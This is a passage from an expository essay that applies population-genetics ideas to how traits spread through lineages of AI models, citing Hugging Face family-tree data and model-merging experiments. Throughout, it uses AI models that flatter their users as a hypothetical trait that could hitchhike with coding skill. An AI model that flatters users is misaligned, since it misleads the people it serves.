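| 10,000 | 10,000 generations | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 2,500 generations | 2,350 |

Gillespie found that draft makes neutral variation decrease as population size grows, which reverses the usual relationship, and makes harmful variants take over more often. The decline eventually stops because sweeps in a large population start to overlap and slow each other down.

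Mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, have their own DNA, which recombines very little. Casillas and Barbadilla report that the diversity of this DNA is similar across distantly related species regardless of population size, and may reflect only the time since the last sweep. They cite an estimate that natural selection favoured about 58% of the changes that became established in the mitochondrial proteins of invertebrates, compared with about 12% in vertebrates. The invertebrate figure suggests that sweeps are common in that group.

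### Different effective sizes for new and old variants

Weissman and Barton (2012) argue in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* that it is generally misleading to treat draft as stronger drift by putting the smaller Ne into the usual formulas. Their reason is that drift dominates over short periods, while sweeps matter more over long ones.

For example, in the table's population of 40,000, a new neutral variant starts with one copy and has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations, while the chance of a sweep in that time is only 0.4%. The relevant size for the new variant is therefore close to 40,000. A variant carried by half of the population would need tens of thousands of generations to disappear or take over by drift alone. Sweeps occur every 2,500 generations on average, so one will almost certainly eliminate the variant or spread it to the whole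 population first, and an effective size of 2,350 better predicts what happens to it.

Weissman and Barton observed this change in simulations of sexual populations. They gave every individual a unique marker and measured how quickly marker diversity fell. Diversity fell at first as slowly as the headcount implied, then faster because of sweeps. Geneticists usually estimate Ne from old, common variants, since these contribute most of the measurable diversity. Weissman and Barton warn that using such estimates to calculate the strength of selection against rare variants in fruit flies could give results that are wrong by orders of magnitude.

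In one set of simulations, interference from other sweeps greatly reduced the chance that variants with small advantages would spread, but it hardly affected variants with large advantages. Two traits of the same age can therefore need different effective sizes if selection on them differs in strength.

AI models could show a similar contrast. In the months between major releases, a habit's share might change only slightly as individual users switch models. A release that nearly everyone adopts could then determine all at once which older habits survive. An Ne estimated from the months between releases would be far too large for predicting which habits will still exist in ten years.

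### Evidence from living populations

Laboratory evolution provides the most direct evidence of clonal interference. Weissman and Barton note that researchers have repeatedly observed it in evolving populations of viruses, bacteria and more complex microbes. They also cite an estimate that interference makes HIV adapt about four times more slowly during chronic infection.

Comparisons between species are harder to interpret. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimated Ne for 120 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms by dividing genetic diversity by the mutation rate. The estimates ranged from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88.3 million for a species of single-celled *Paramecium*. A tenfold increase in headcount corresponded to only a 1.23-fold increase in Ne. Genetic draft would produce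 a weak relationship like this, but so could errors in the headcounts, which Lewin and Eyre-Walker had to approximate from population density and geographic range.

Lewin and Eyre-Walker also compared diversity at DNA sites where mutations change a protein with diversity at sites where they don't. A high ratio suggests that selection is removing few harmful variants. The ratio had no clear relationship with effective population size (Ne) until they took the mode of reproduction into account. It then fell as Ne rose, and asexual species had higher ratios than sexual species with the same Ne. They suggest hitchhiking as an explanation, because a sweep in an asexual species removes variation from the whole genome, and harmful variants then return to their usual level sooner than neutral ones do.

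But the high ratio has other possible explanations. In one asexual duckweed, researchers have attributed it partly to the plant's simple body and life cycle, which may make some genes less important. Asexual species also had less diversity than sexual ones with the same Ne. Because Ne is diversity divided by the mutation rate, this mainly indicates a lower mutation rate and isn't separate evidence of sweeps.

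### What is known about linked traits in AI

Copying a model's weights certainly copies all its learned dispositions, and Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance in descriptive data. It is still conjecture that users spread dispositions they didn't choose, or that such hitchhiking strongly affects which dispositions become common. To test this, researchers would need to measure the dispositions of many models, record why people adopted each model, and follow their shares through several rounds of releases.

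The size of the effect depends on how complete the sweeps are. Suppose a model and its copies end up with a share *y* of the population, and everything else shrinks in proportion. Two randomly chosen individuals are both copies of that model, and so have the same traits, with probability *y*². The sweep therefore lowers the expected variety of unrelated traits by a fraction *y*². A model that reaches half of the population removes a quarter of the variety. In the Hugging Face figures, no model had more than 2.8% of downloads, and a sweep to that share removes less than 0.1%. Hitchhiking is probably much stronger if a few closed models serve most users, or if most derivatives come from a few base models.

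Linked traits can separate more easily in AI than in asexual organisms. A developer that notices flattery in its best coding model can train the model to flatter less without waiting for a lucky mutation. But this works only for traits that someone notices and wants to change. A trait that nobody tests for will stay with the coding skill unless further training happens to alter it.

### Model merging as recombination

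People can also combine traits from two models by merging them. Gilestro calls merging a form of sexual reproduction and tested how well the comparison holds. Most experiments used *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that engineers train on a new task while leaving the base model unchanged. Gilestro trained three adapters on the same base model, each for a different kind of task, then merged them into one.

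| Base model | Tasks | Accuracy of best specialist | Accuracy of merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Easy | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | Easy | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Easy | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Hard | 0.41 | 0.41 |

On easy tasks, the merged models were better overall than any of their parents. Around 1930, Muller and the statistician Ronald Fisher attributed this advantage to sex, through which useful variants from separate lineages can combine in one descendant instead of competing.

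On hard tasks, the merged model only matched the best specialist. Merging usually averages the parents' weights, so a change found in only one of three parents is reduced to a third of its strength, whereas genes pass to offspring intact or not at all. When Gilestro kept the specialists separate and sent each question to the one trained for it, accuracy on the hard tasks rose to 0.50.

A longer experiment followed three lineages of adapters for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one of six skills, such as answering science questions, and practised examples of its earlier skills. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so at first merging could combine different skills. Gilestro compared several merging rules, with three training runs for each.

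| Rule | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge for three generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge every generation with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge every generation with another lineage | 0.27 |

The lineages that had to merge with each other every generation kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, but then their accuracy collapsed from 0.65 to 0.27. One suspected cause was that the parents had learned conflicting ways of answering, because some tasks required "yes" or "no" while others required "1" or "2". But introducing the conflicting tasks earlier or later hardly changed when the collapse came. The collapse might be due to the adapters' growing age or the number of skills they had learned, which the experiment couldn't separate.

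Optional merging avoided the collapse. Lineages that could refuse a harmful merge had an early lead of 0.68 to 0.60 over those that never merged, but the two groups finished level. Every lineage eventually learned all six skills, so merging could only help them learn the skills sooner. Replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation didn't change this result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about populations in which some lineages never acquire a useful skill on their own.

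Merging can fail when two networks have learned conflicting responses to the same inputs. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers that started from the same network but learned different labels for some of the same images. As the share of conflicting labels increased, the accuracy of the merged network fell from 0.97 to 0.03. When two networks learned different classes without any conflict, each scored about 0.50 on the full set of classes, but the merged network scored 0.955. Separate training alone therefore didn't prevent merging in these experiments.

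Even a successful merge may not separate a useful trait from a harmful one. Averaging a skilled coding model that flatters users with a candid but less skilled one tends to dilute both the skill and the flattery. Developers can get around this by making many merges with different proportions and keeping the best. Gilestro found that this screening worked better on hard tasks than choosing the proportions in advance. But if developers screen only for coding skill, how much the selected model flatters users still depends largely on chance.

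Merging is also uncommon. Gilestro mentions thousands of merged models, while Hugging Face has more than three million models. Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture, and all the language-model merges in these experiments combined adapters for a single base model, so they recombined traits within a lineage. Suppose one new model in 300 is a merge and a sweep takes fifteen generations. A line of descent then has about a 5% chance of including at least one merge during the sweep, so most traits initially linked to the winning trait will stay with it unless someone deliberately trains them away.

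## When one parent leaves thousands of descendants

A sweep takes many generations to make everyone a descendant of one individual, but a parent with an enormous number of offspring can become the ancestor of much of the population in a single generation. In *sweepstakes reproduction*, a few parents supply a large part of the next generation, through luck or some advantage, while most leave no offspring. The marine biologist Dennis Hedgecock proposed the idea in 1994 to explain why the effective sizes of some sea animal populations seemed far too small for their numbers. A female cod releases millions of eggs and almost all of the young die, so one well-timed spawning can produce a noticeable share of the survivors.

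People can copy a stored model any number of times, so the same thing can easily happen to AI models. Suppose there are 10,000 models in one generation and 10,000 in the next. One model has 5,000 descendants, another 5,000 models have one each, and the other 4,999 have none. The variance in offspring number is about 2,500, and dividing N − 1 by it gives an Ne of about 4. Two descendants picked at random each have a one in two chance of belonging to the large family, so they share a parent about one time in four, which matches this Ne.

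### Two populations with an effective size of 4

Ne can be just as small under *one-to-many transmission*, in which everyone in the next generation copies one of a few randomly chosen role models. Deffner and colleagues calculate that with R role models the variance in offspring number is (N − 1)/R, which makes Ne equal to R. If people picked four of the 10,000 models at random and derived all the new ones from those four, Ne would again be 4.

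Yet the two populations behave differently. Suppose 10% of the models flatter their users and flattery doesn't affect which models people copy. In both populations, flattery's share typically changes by 15 percentage points in one generation. With four role models, there is a 66% chance that none of them flatters, in which case flattery disappears. With one large family, flattery's share falls to about 5% nine times out of ten and otherwise rises to about 55%.

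| | Four random role models | One model with half of all descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Ne | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a type with a 10% share disappears in one generation | 66% | Practically zero |
| Chance that its share rises to at least half | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that three random descendants share a parent | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
| Average number of different parents among ten random descendants | 3.8 | 6.0 |

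The effective size reflects the chance that two descendants share a parent. It doesn't determine the chance that three or ten do, and these chances differ greatly when one family is very large.

Deffner and colleagues also simulated people who copy only their neighbours in a social network. When new members preferred to connect to people who already had many connections, a few central individuals influenced almost everyone and Ne fell well below the headcount. AI models might spread similarly, since Laufer and colleagues suggest that people tend to choose models that are already popular and well documented.

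Another of their simulations shows that Ne can be high even when diversity is low. When people began to copy common variants disproportionately often, Ne dropped immediately but soon returned to almost the full headcount. It recovered because nearly everyone had the same variant by then, so people no longer had a reason to prefer one role model to another.

### Many lines of descent merging at once

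In a Wright–Fisher population of 10,000, a parent with ten or more offspring appears only about once in 900 generations. Eldon's *Gene genealogies in highly fecund populations with skewed offspring distribution* therefore classifies the Wright–Fisher model as one of small offspring numbers. Kingman's coalescent, in which lines of descent merge two at a time, assumes that families are small. If one parent supplies half of a generation, about half of the lines in any sample merge at that parent.

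Eldon and Wakeley (2006), in *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*, studied a simple model in which this can happen. It resembles the Moran process, and at most steps one random individual makes a single copy of itself, which replaces someone else. Occasionally, with a probability of $N^{-\gamma}$ per step, the offspring of the chosen individual replace a fraction ψ of the whole population. Looking backwards through such a jackpot, each line of descent has a probability ψ of leading to the lucky parent. If there are *b* lines, the chance that exactly *k* of them do so is

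$$P(k) = \binom{b}{k}\,\psi^k(1-\psi)^{b-k}$$

With ten lines and a ψ of one half, five lines merge on average, and there is a 95% chance that more than two do.

Even rare jackpots can matter. In a Moran population of 10,000, ordinary births and deaths have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of merging a given pair of lines each generation. A jackpot that replaces half of the population has a 1 in 4 chance of merging the pair, so one such jackpot every 1,250 generations has as much effect on the pair as all the ordinary births and deaths together. In a large population, jackpots dominate if γ is below 2 and become negligible if it is above 2. Eldon and Wakeley found five possible descriptions of genetic diversity in a large population of this kind, only one of which matches the usual theory.

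Real jackpots vary in size. The mathematicians Jim Pitman and Serik Sagitov introduced a family of trees, the *Λ-coalescents*, in which Λ describes how often jackpots of each size occur. *Analysis of DNA sequence variation within marine species using Beta-coalescents* (2012) explains that the family includes Kingman's coalescent and Eldon and Wakeley's version, in which all jackpots are the same size. The star, in which all lines merge at a single ancestor, is the opposite extreme from Kingman's coalescent. A wider family, the *Ξ-coalescents*, allows several groups of lines to merge at the same moment, as they would if several popular models each left thousands of descendants.

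A Λ-coalescent needs an entire description of jackpot sizes where Kingman's needs one number. Nobody has estimated such a description for AI models.

### Rapid improvement produces similar trees

Very large families can also build up gradually. Neher and Hallatschek (2012), in *Genealogies of rapidly adapting populations*, simulated an asexual population in which mutations constantly change how well individuals reproduce. Even the best individuals have only slightly more offspring than average, but their offspring inherit the advantage and pass it on, so after many generations a few of the best individuals have an enormous number of descendants.

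Two randomly chosen individuals are usually of average quality, and there are so many average individuals that the two rarely share a recent ancestor. Their more distant ancestors tend to have been among the best in the population at the time. Since there were only a few of those, many lineages merge within a short period, which looks like a single large merger over a longer timescale.

The resulting tree is close to the *Bolthausen–Sznitman coalescent*, a member of the Λ family. The rate at which *k* sampled lines all merge at once is the rate for two lines divided by *k* − 1. Three lines therefore merge at once half as often as two lines do, and ten lines a ninth as often. In Kingman's coalescent, mergers of three or more lines at once practically never happen in a large population. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (2013) gives the equivalent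 distribution of family sizes, in which the probability of *n* descendants falls as $n^{-2}$, so families with more than 1,000 descendants are a tenth as common as families with more than 100.

Desai, Walczak and Fisher reached the same conclusion with a slightly different model in *Genetic Diversity and the Structure of Genealogies in Rapidly Adapting Populations* (2012). Neither group had a rigorous proof, but *Rigorous results for a population model with selection II* (2015) gave one for certain combinations of mutation rate and advantage.

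Population size, N, has little influence on these trees. Neher and Hallatschek found that the typical time for two lines to merge grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of N. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million lengthens this time by only about a quarter, whereas in Kingman's coalescent it would become a thousand times as long. Standard methods that assume Kingman's coalescent can also give false results. In the simulations, they would have indicated that the population had recently expanded, although its size was constant.

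The conditions in these simulations partly resemble AI development, where developers build on their best models and improve them continually. But the simulated improvements come in many small random steps, while a new AI model can be a large, deliberate step. Large steps would probably make the trees even more uneven.

### Sudden jumps and rare variants

*The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive skew* (Der and Plotkin, 2013) describes a "jump and hold" pattern. In a population where all the drift comes from jackpots, a type's share stays constant for a long time and then changes abruptly. Someone who observed only the periods without change would greatly underestimate the drift.

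The jumps also make more common types usually seem to do better, even without an advantage, because they have more chances to win a jackpot. Okada and Hallatschek (2021) analyse this bias in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*. In the example with one large family, the flattering models made up 10% of the population and lost half of their share nine times out of ten. Rare, large gains kept their average share unchanged, but an observer of a typical case would see a decline and might think that users disliked flattery.

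Der and Plotkin compared populations with the same variance size and mutation rate but different patterns of reproduction. Two random individuals differ equally often in all of them, but in larger samples the Wright–Fisher model produces the fewest variants and the star produces the most. In a sample of 100 individuals, the star produces almost ten times as many variable sites as Wright–Fisher. Most of the extra variants are rare, because the lines of descent stay separate for a long time and a mutation on one line appears in only one member of the sample. If public models had a tree like this, a survey would find many habits that occur in just one model.

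A survey of market shares at a single moment may not reveal whether steady drift or rare upheavals produced them. Der and Plotkin show that at one particular mutation rate, the Wright–Fisher and star models lead to exactly the same long-run distribution of shares. Distinguishing the two patterns may therefore require following the shares over time.

A larger population is not necessarily more diverse. Alter and Louzoun's *Population Growth Combined with Wide Offspring Distributions can Increase Fixation Rate* reports that diversity falls as the population grows in a large class of models with rare, very large families. More parents mean more chances that one will have an extraordinarily large family, and for many realistic distributions of family size, this reduces diversity more than the additional individuals increase it.

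### The odds for a useful newcomer

Jackpots reduce Ne much more than they reduce a newcomer's chance of spreading a useful trait, even though a small Ne makes such spread difficult in the usual theory. Suppose a population of one million follows the Moran rules, except that once every 50 generations, on average, the offspring of one random parent replace half of it. The jackpots lower Ne from about 500,000 to about 200. The table gives the chance that a single newcomer with a 5% advantage takes over.

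| Population of one million | Ne | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Without jackpots | 500,000 | 4.8% |
| With jackpots | 200 | 3.4% |
| With jackpots, as predicted by the usual formula | 200 | 0.002% |

The usual formula is wrong by a factor of about 1,700. It treats drift as a constant series of small shocks, which a newcomer with a 5% advantage seldom survives when Ne is so far below the headcount. In this population, dozens of generations typically pass between jackpots. A jackpot removes about half of the newcomer's descendants, but an advantage above about 1.4% lets them double in 50 generations. Once they are numerous, they are almost certain to take over eventually.

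Der and Plotkin cite their earlier work with Charles Epstein, which showed that among populations in the Λ family with the same variance size, a favoured type has the lowest chance of fixation in the Wright–Fisher population.

If the headcount is held fixed instead, small improvements are much less likely to spread than in an ordinary population, though still more likely than one would expect from Ne alone. *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population with skewed offspring distribution* (2023) considers jackpots of many sizes, whose distribution depends on a number α between 1 and 2, with smaller values giving larger jackpots. For moderately strong selection, a newcomer with advantage $s$ has a chance of taking over proportional to $s^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. If α is 1.5, halving the advantage cuts this chance to a quarter, rather than to half as in a Wright–Fisher population.

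### Luck and selection in Atlantic cod

A large family may result from luck or from an advantage that the offspring inherit. Árnason, Koskela and colleagues (2023), in *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps*, tried to tell the two apart in Atlantic cod. A female might happen to spawn just as the plankton her larvae eat becomes abundant. Or her young might survive because their genes help them through a series of challenges, from finding food to avoiding predators.

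The researchers sequenced fish from two sites in Iceland and counted how many genetic variants were rare, common or in between. They then compared these counts with three models. The first was Kingman's coalescent, which has no sweepstakes, with various histories of population growth and decline. In the second, a few parents left huge numbers of offspring by chance. The third had repeated selective sweeps.

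Luck and selection affect the genome differently. A lucky pair of fish passes on all four of its copies of each chromosome, so the model with random jackpots predicts bumps in the number of variants at intermediate frequencies. A selective sweep makes one useful mutation and the variants close to it more common, while recombination separates more distant variants from the mutation.

The cod had no such bumps. They had fewer variants of intermediate frequency than the model of random jackpots predicted, and more variants carried by less than 12% or more than 88% of the population. Kingman's coalescent fitted worse than the jackpot model, even with population growth. The model with repeated sweeps fitted best, and it implied more selection in the parts of the genome that code for proteins or regulate them, as expected if selection was the cause.

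The case for selection is strong but incomplete. A model of random jackpots fit the rarest variants better than the sweep model did. To explain how variants were associated along the chromosomes, Árnason and colleagues also had to assume that about a tenth of the sweeps affected whole chromosomes. A temporary collapse in population size could have the same effect. The sweep model also leaves out competing sweeps and changes in population size.

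Other species may differ. *Sweepstake reproductive success and collective dispersal produce chaotic genetic patchiness*, a study of an animal that releases its eggs and sperm into the water, found that a model of random jackpots fit the data from every group of young better than Kingman's coalescent did. It did not test a model with selective sweeps.

The method used for cod won't work for most AI models, because it relies on recombination. When people copy a model's weights, all of its traits spread together, whether the model was better or just lucky. A more promising test would be whether success is inherited. If a model became popular because a well-known website happened to mention it, its derivatives should do no better than others once that publicity ends. If the model has a real advantage that fine-tuning preserves, its derivatives should keep doing better.

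### Family trees of 1.86 million public models

The best available data on the family sizes of AI models come from Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models and linked each derivative to the parent its publisher listed. To measure how much relatives resemble each other, they used only fine-tuned models and counted how often various family relationships occurred among them.

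| Relationship | Number |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models with a listed parent | 191,072 |
| Fine-tuned models whose parent is also fine-tuned | 40,922 |
| Fine-tuned models whose parent and grandparent are both fine-tuned | 10,965 |
| Pairs of models with the same parent | 119,795,843 |
| Groups of three models with the same parent | 193,010,561,824 |

These counts give an estimate of how uneven reproduction is. Of the roughly 18 billion possible pairs of fine-tuned models, about one in 150 shares a parent, so by definition the inbreeding effective size (Ne) is about 150. The ratio of Ne to all 1.86 million models is about 0.00008, close to the figure for Montbéliarde cattle.

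An effective population size of 150 is not an adequate summary because it underestimates how often three models share a parent. In a Wright–Fisher population of that size, three randomly chosen models would share a parent about once in 23,000 draws. On Hugging Face they share one about once in 6,000, nearly four times as often. The ratio of this rate to the rate for pairs also implies that at least one model has more than 4,800 fine-tuned offspring. Kingman's coalescent does not account for families that large.

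The estimate of 150 has serious limitations as a measure of chance. It combines models from several years, so older parents had more time to gain offspring. Parents also had very different prospects, because a new model from a famous developer attracts more attention than a student's experiment. Publishers don't always list a parent. Laufer and colleagues also count different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model as separate families, although the company made them together. The true concentration could therefore be higher or lower than estimated.

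The trees vary in shape as well as size. Many consist of one popular model and its direct offspring, but some models are nearly 40 generations away from their root. Only about a fifth of fine-tuned models have a parent that is also fine-tuned. Two models picked at random from this group have about a one in 70 chance of sharing a parent, so parentage is even more concentrated in this group than among fine-tuned models as a whole.

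Like siblings, cousins and other models of the same generation closely resemble each other, and relatives are generally less similar the more generations separate them. Laufer and colleagues also found that many individual traits change in a consistent direction from parent to child.

| Trait | What happens from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15% of cases, usually towards fewer commercial restrictions |
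| Task | Changes in 23% of cases, for example from text generation to classification |
| Language | Support narrows, most often to English |
| Documentation | Shrinks to about half the length |

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", but genetic drift has no preferred direction. If licences changed at random, even the best ranking of them would account for only about half of the changes, whereas the ranking they found accounts for 84%. Publishers apparently prefer looser licences, even though, as Laufer and colleagues note, the change often violates the parent's licence. A large population would not prevent these trends, because they don't depend on chance.

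### Derivatives that nobody runs

It is less clear whether all of these derivatives should count as offspring. Fisheries biologists don't count every egg, and Árnason and colleagues define an individual's reproductive success as the number of its offspring that go on to reproduce. By that definition, a derivative that someone uploaded to Hugging Face and nobody has run since would not count yet. It is perhaps most like a seed, because it can lie unused for years and still produce descendants if someone finds it.

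For a habit stored in the weights, a reasonable rule is to count a derivative only after someone has deployed it or built another model from it. Applying this rule requires data on use, which are scarce. Laufer and colleagues report that only about 6% of the models on Hugging Face can run through the site's own services. The other 94% may still be in use, since people can download them and run them on their own computers.

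Leaving out unused derivatives may change Ne greatly or not at all. In the example with 10,000 models, suppose people use only a tenth of all derivatives, regardless of the parent. The large family shrinks from 5,000 to 500, and the other families together shrink by the same proportion. Two randomly chosen derivatives from those still in use share a parent one time in four, as before, so the inbreeding size is still 4.

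Now suppose people use only a tenth of the popular model's derivatives, because most of them are beginners' exercises, but use all the derivatives of the other models. The large family then makes up 500 of 5,500 survivors, and two survivors picked at random share a parent about once in 120 tries. The inbreeding size is therefore about 120 rather than 4. The opposite could happen if a famous parent makes its derivatives easier to find and more likely to be used. Total downloads aren't enough to determine the inbreeding size, because it also depends on whether the derivatives of popular models are used more or less often than those of obscure ones.

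## Developers as partly separate islands

The estimate of 150 for Hugging Face treats all public models as one population, in which any model could be the parent of any other. But developers mostly build on their own models, data and code, and borrow only some things from competitors. Population geneticists usually describe this kind of partial separation with the *island model*, which Wright introduced in 1931 along with the concept of effective population size.

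### Wright's island model

The model has D islands with N individuals each. Every island follows the Wright–Fisher rules, except that a share *m* of each new generation are migrants, whose parents are equally likely to live on any of the other islands.

Drift acts on each island separately and makes the islands different, while migration makes them more alike. *FST*, or the fixation index, is the share of the population's variety that lies between islands rather than within them:

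$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_S}{H_T}$$

Here $H_T$ is the chance that two random individuals from the whole population differ, and $H_S$ is the same chance for two individuals from one island. If 20% of individuals flatter on one island and 80% on another, $H_T$ is 0.50 and $H_S$ is 0.32, so $F_{ST}$ is 0.36. $F_{ST}$ is 0 if all islands have the same shares, and 1 if each island has only one type and the types differ between islands.

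To see what determines FST, trace two individuals from the same island backwards. In each generation, their lines merge with probability 1/N, and at least one of them leads to another island with a probability of about 2*m*. If there are many islands, lines that have separated are unlikely to meet again soon. FST is then approximately the chance that the lines merge before they separate:

$$F_{ST} \approx \frac{1/N}{1/N + 2m} = \frac{1}{1+2Nm}$$

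FST depends on the population size and the migration rate only through their product, N*m*, the number of migrants that reach an island each generation. One migrant is a smaller share of a larger island and changes it less, but a larger island also drifts more slowly, and the two effects cancel. An island of a thousand and an island of a million that each receive one migrant per generation both have an FST of one third.

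*Population structure*, a set of teaching slides from the University of British Columbia, also gives Wright's formula for how much islands vary around the average. The table uses the single-parent version of this formula for a type with an average share of 50%.

| Migrants per island per generation | FST | Islands where the type's share is below 5% or above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 75% |
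| 1 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.05 | Practically none |

Large islands take a very long time to reach these long-run values. With a million individuals each and one migrant per generation, islands that start out alike need hundreds of thousands of generations to develop most of their eventual differences. Over the few generations that matter for AI, islands of that size would hardly drift.

### Stable islands raise the total effective size

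In Wright's model, dividing a population into islands weakens drift in the population as a whole, even though each island is smaller than the total. Nei and Takahata (1993), in *Effective Population Size, Genetic Diversity, and Coalescence Time in Subdivided Populations*, derived a formula in which the effective size can be much larger than the actual number of individuals.

If Ne is the average number of generations back to the common ancestor of two individuals chosen from the whole population, the single-parent formula is

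$$N_e \approx DN + \frac{(D-1)^2}{2mD}$$

The first term is the headcount. The second is the extra time that lines on different islands need to reach the same island, and it grows as migration becomes rarer. For four islands with a million instances each, the results are:

| Migrants per island | Ne of the whole population |
|---|---|
| 10,000 per generation | 4.0 million |
| One per generation | 5.1 million |
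| One per 100 generations | 117 million |

Each island has a guaranteed number of places, so a type that takes over one island can crowd out types on the others only through its few migrants. Drift still removes variety within each island, but the islands lose different types, so the population as a whole keeps more types than an undivided one would.

Deffner and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated social networks. When people copied only from small, tightly connected neighbourhoods, Ne exceeded the headcount, because no one could influence many more people than anyone else. In networks with random connections, Ne equalled the headcount regardless of the number of connections.

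### Islands that contribute unequally

The guarantee disappears if some islands supply more of the future population than others. Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, concluded that subdivision usually lowers Ne once a model allows for such differences and for islands that die out. For islands of equal size, their formula simplifies to

$$N_e \approx \frac{DN}{(1+V)(1-F_{ST})}$$

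V is the variance in how much the islands contribute to the distant future, with the average contribution set to 1. Ne increases with FST, which measures how much the islands differ, and decreases with V.

Suppose the four islands exchange many migrants, so that FST is close to zero. If one island provides 70% of the distant future population's ancestry and the others provide 10% each, V is 1.08 and Ne falls from 4 million to 1.9 million. If one island provides all of it, V is 3 and Ne is 1 million. Hössjer analyses this last case as a "source" that sends migrants to a "sink" and receives none. Unless migration is very rare, the effective size depends only on the source.

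Ne can be low even when islands contribute equally in the long run. Hössjer also considers migration that varies at random, so that in any one generation all the parents of an island's members live on a single island. Four islands of a million members each then have an Ne of only about a million, because any two lines of descent, traced back in time, soon reach the same island and stay together until they merge.

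### When islands die and others refound them

A new colony often starts from a few individuals, which lowers Ne much further. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, added this process to the island model. In each generation, some islands lose their whole population, and founders from elsewhere replace it. Slatkin assumed that a new colony grows to full size within one generation, which is much more plausible for AI models than for insects.

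In this example, the four islands have a million instances each and no ordinary migration, and each island has a 10% chance of dying out in each generation. When an island dies out, one stored model from another island refounds it, and copies of that model fill all million places at once.

Two instances on the same island descend from a single founder that arrived, on average, ten generations ago. For two instances on different islands, tracing back about 16 generations leads to a refounding that puts their lines on the same island, and the lines merge another ten generations before that. Three quarters of random pairs are on different islands, so the average for all pairs is about 22 generations. The effective size is therefore about 22 in a population of 4 million.

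| Islands | Instances per island | Founders of each new colony | Ne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 million | One | 22 |
| 4 | 1 billion | One | 22 |
| 40 | 1 million | One | 210 |
| 4 | 1 million | 100 from the same island | 1,010 |
| 4 | 1 million | 100 from all the other islands | 2,070 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 million from the same island | 910,000 |

With one founder, ten times as many islands make Ne about ten times as large, but running a thousand times as many instances does not change it. If the four islands start with separate lineages, the effective number of lineages is 4 at first. It takes twenty-odd generations on average for all the islands to run the same lineage, which would be roughly 6 to 24 years with generations of three months to a year.

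Slatkin used the term *propagule pool* for when all the founders come from one island, and *migrant pool* for when they come from the whole population. Mixed founders preserve more variety, which is why Ne doubles in the fifth row. Slatkin also found that when extinctions are much more frequent than migration in a large propagule-pool population, N drops out of the formula for the number of variants, leaving the mutation rate, the extinction rate and the number of islands.

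Extinctions can make the surviving islands more alike or more different. Slatkin found that when islands exchange migrants only with each other, refounding an extinct island makes them more alike, because it spreads one island's types to another. When all the migrants come from an unchanging outside source, refounding can make the islands more different, because a few founders are a poor sample of the source and further migration corrects the error slowly. Developers who copy each other resemble islands that exchange migrants, and developers who all learn from the same human-written text resemble islands that draw on an outside source.

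*Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* compared 60 small water flea populations that frequently die out and start again with a single large, stable one. The small populations had less genetic diversity, and selection was less effective at removing harmful variants and spreading useful ones. Younger and more isolated populations were less diverse and differed more from the others, as the propagule pool model predicts.

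### Migration and extinction among developers

If developers are the islands, several things can cross between them, and each carries different traits.

| Event among developers | Equivalent in the model | Traits that can spread |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds on another's openly released weights | Migration, or refounding if the new model replaces all its own | Everything in the weights |
| A developer trains a model on another's outputs (distillation) | Migration | Behaviour that the outputs reveal, and sometimes more |
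| Two developers train on the same dataset | Migration from a common source | Habits that the data teach |
| Researchers change employers | Migration | Training methods and company policies |
| A developer closes, or its customers move to another platform | Extinction and refounding | Everything in the replacement model |

The different ways traits move between developers cannot be added up into a single migration rate. A researcher who changes companies may bring a training method but no weights, so two developers can be well connected for one trait and isolated for another.

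The comparison fails more basically if a developer runs only one model. In Wright's model, an island starts with a mixture of types, and drift slowly removes some of them. A developer with a million instances of one model has a single type from the start. If every developer's model is different, FST for traits in the weights is 1 before any drift. Setting N to a million in 1/(1 + 2N*m*) would be a mistake because the instances don't reproduce independently.

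A trait that a developer adopts from a competitor therefore appears in every copy of its next release at once. Refounding by a single stored model describes this better than steady migration does. But developers choose which competitor to copy, usually because its model is better at something. The four-island calculation treats that choice as random, so it shows only the effect of chance.

### Visitors who teach without moving

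Distillation also differs from biological migration in that the teacher stays where it is. Deffner and colleagues simulated both possibilities for human culture, using two populations of 1,000 people. In one version, people moved permanently and others took their places. In the other, which they call *cultural exchange*, people stayed in their own population but also served as role models for the other.

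Permanent migration did not change the Ne of either population, since everyone still copied one of 1,000 equally influential people. Cultural exchange raised the inbreeding size, because learners had more people to copy. If visitors add 20% to the role models, two learners have a 1 in 1,200 chance of sharing a role model, rather than 1 in 1,000. The variance size stayed the same, because it depends mainly on the number of learners.

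Diversity rose in both versions, and most of the increase came from the first small amount of contact. Ne was therefore a poor guide to how many variants a population had. By analogy, occasional distillation from competitors could bring many new behaviours to a developer's models without making the shares of those behaviours any steadier.

### Real data as immigration

Gilestro also applies the island model to models that learn from their predecessors' output, with training samples as the individuals. Besides *n* samples from its parent, each child model receives *m* samples of verified real data, which are the migrants from a source that never changes. Gilestro's *m* is a number of samples, so it corresponds to N*m* in the island model.

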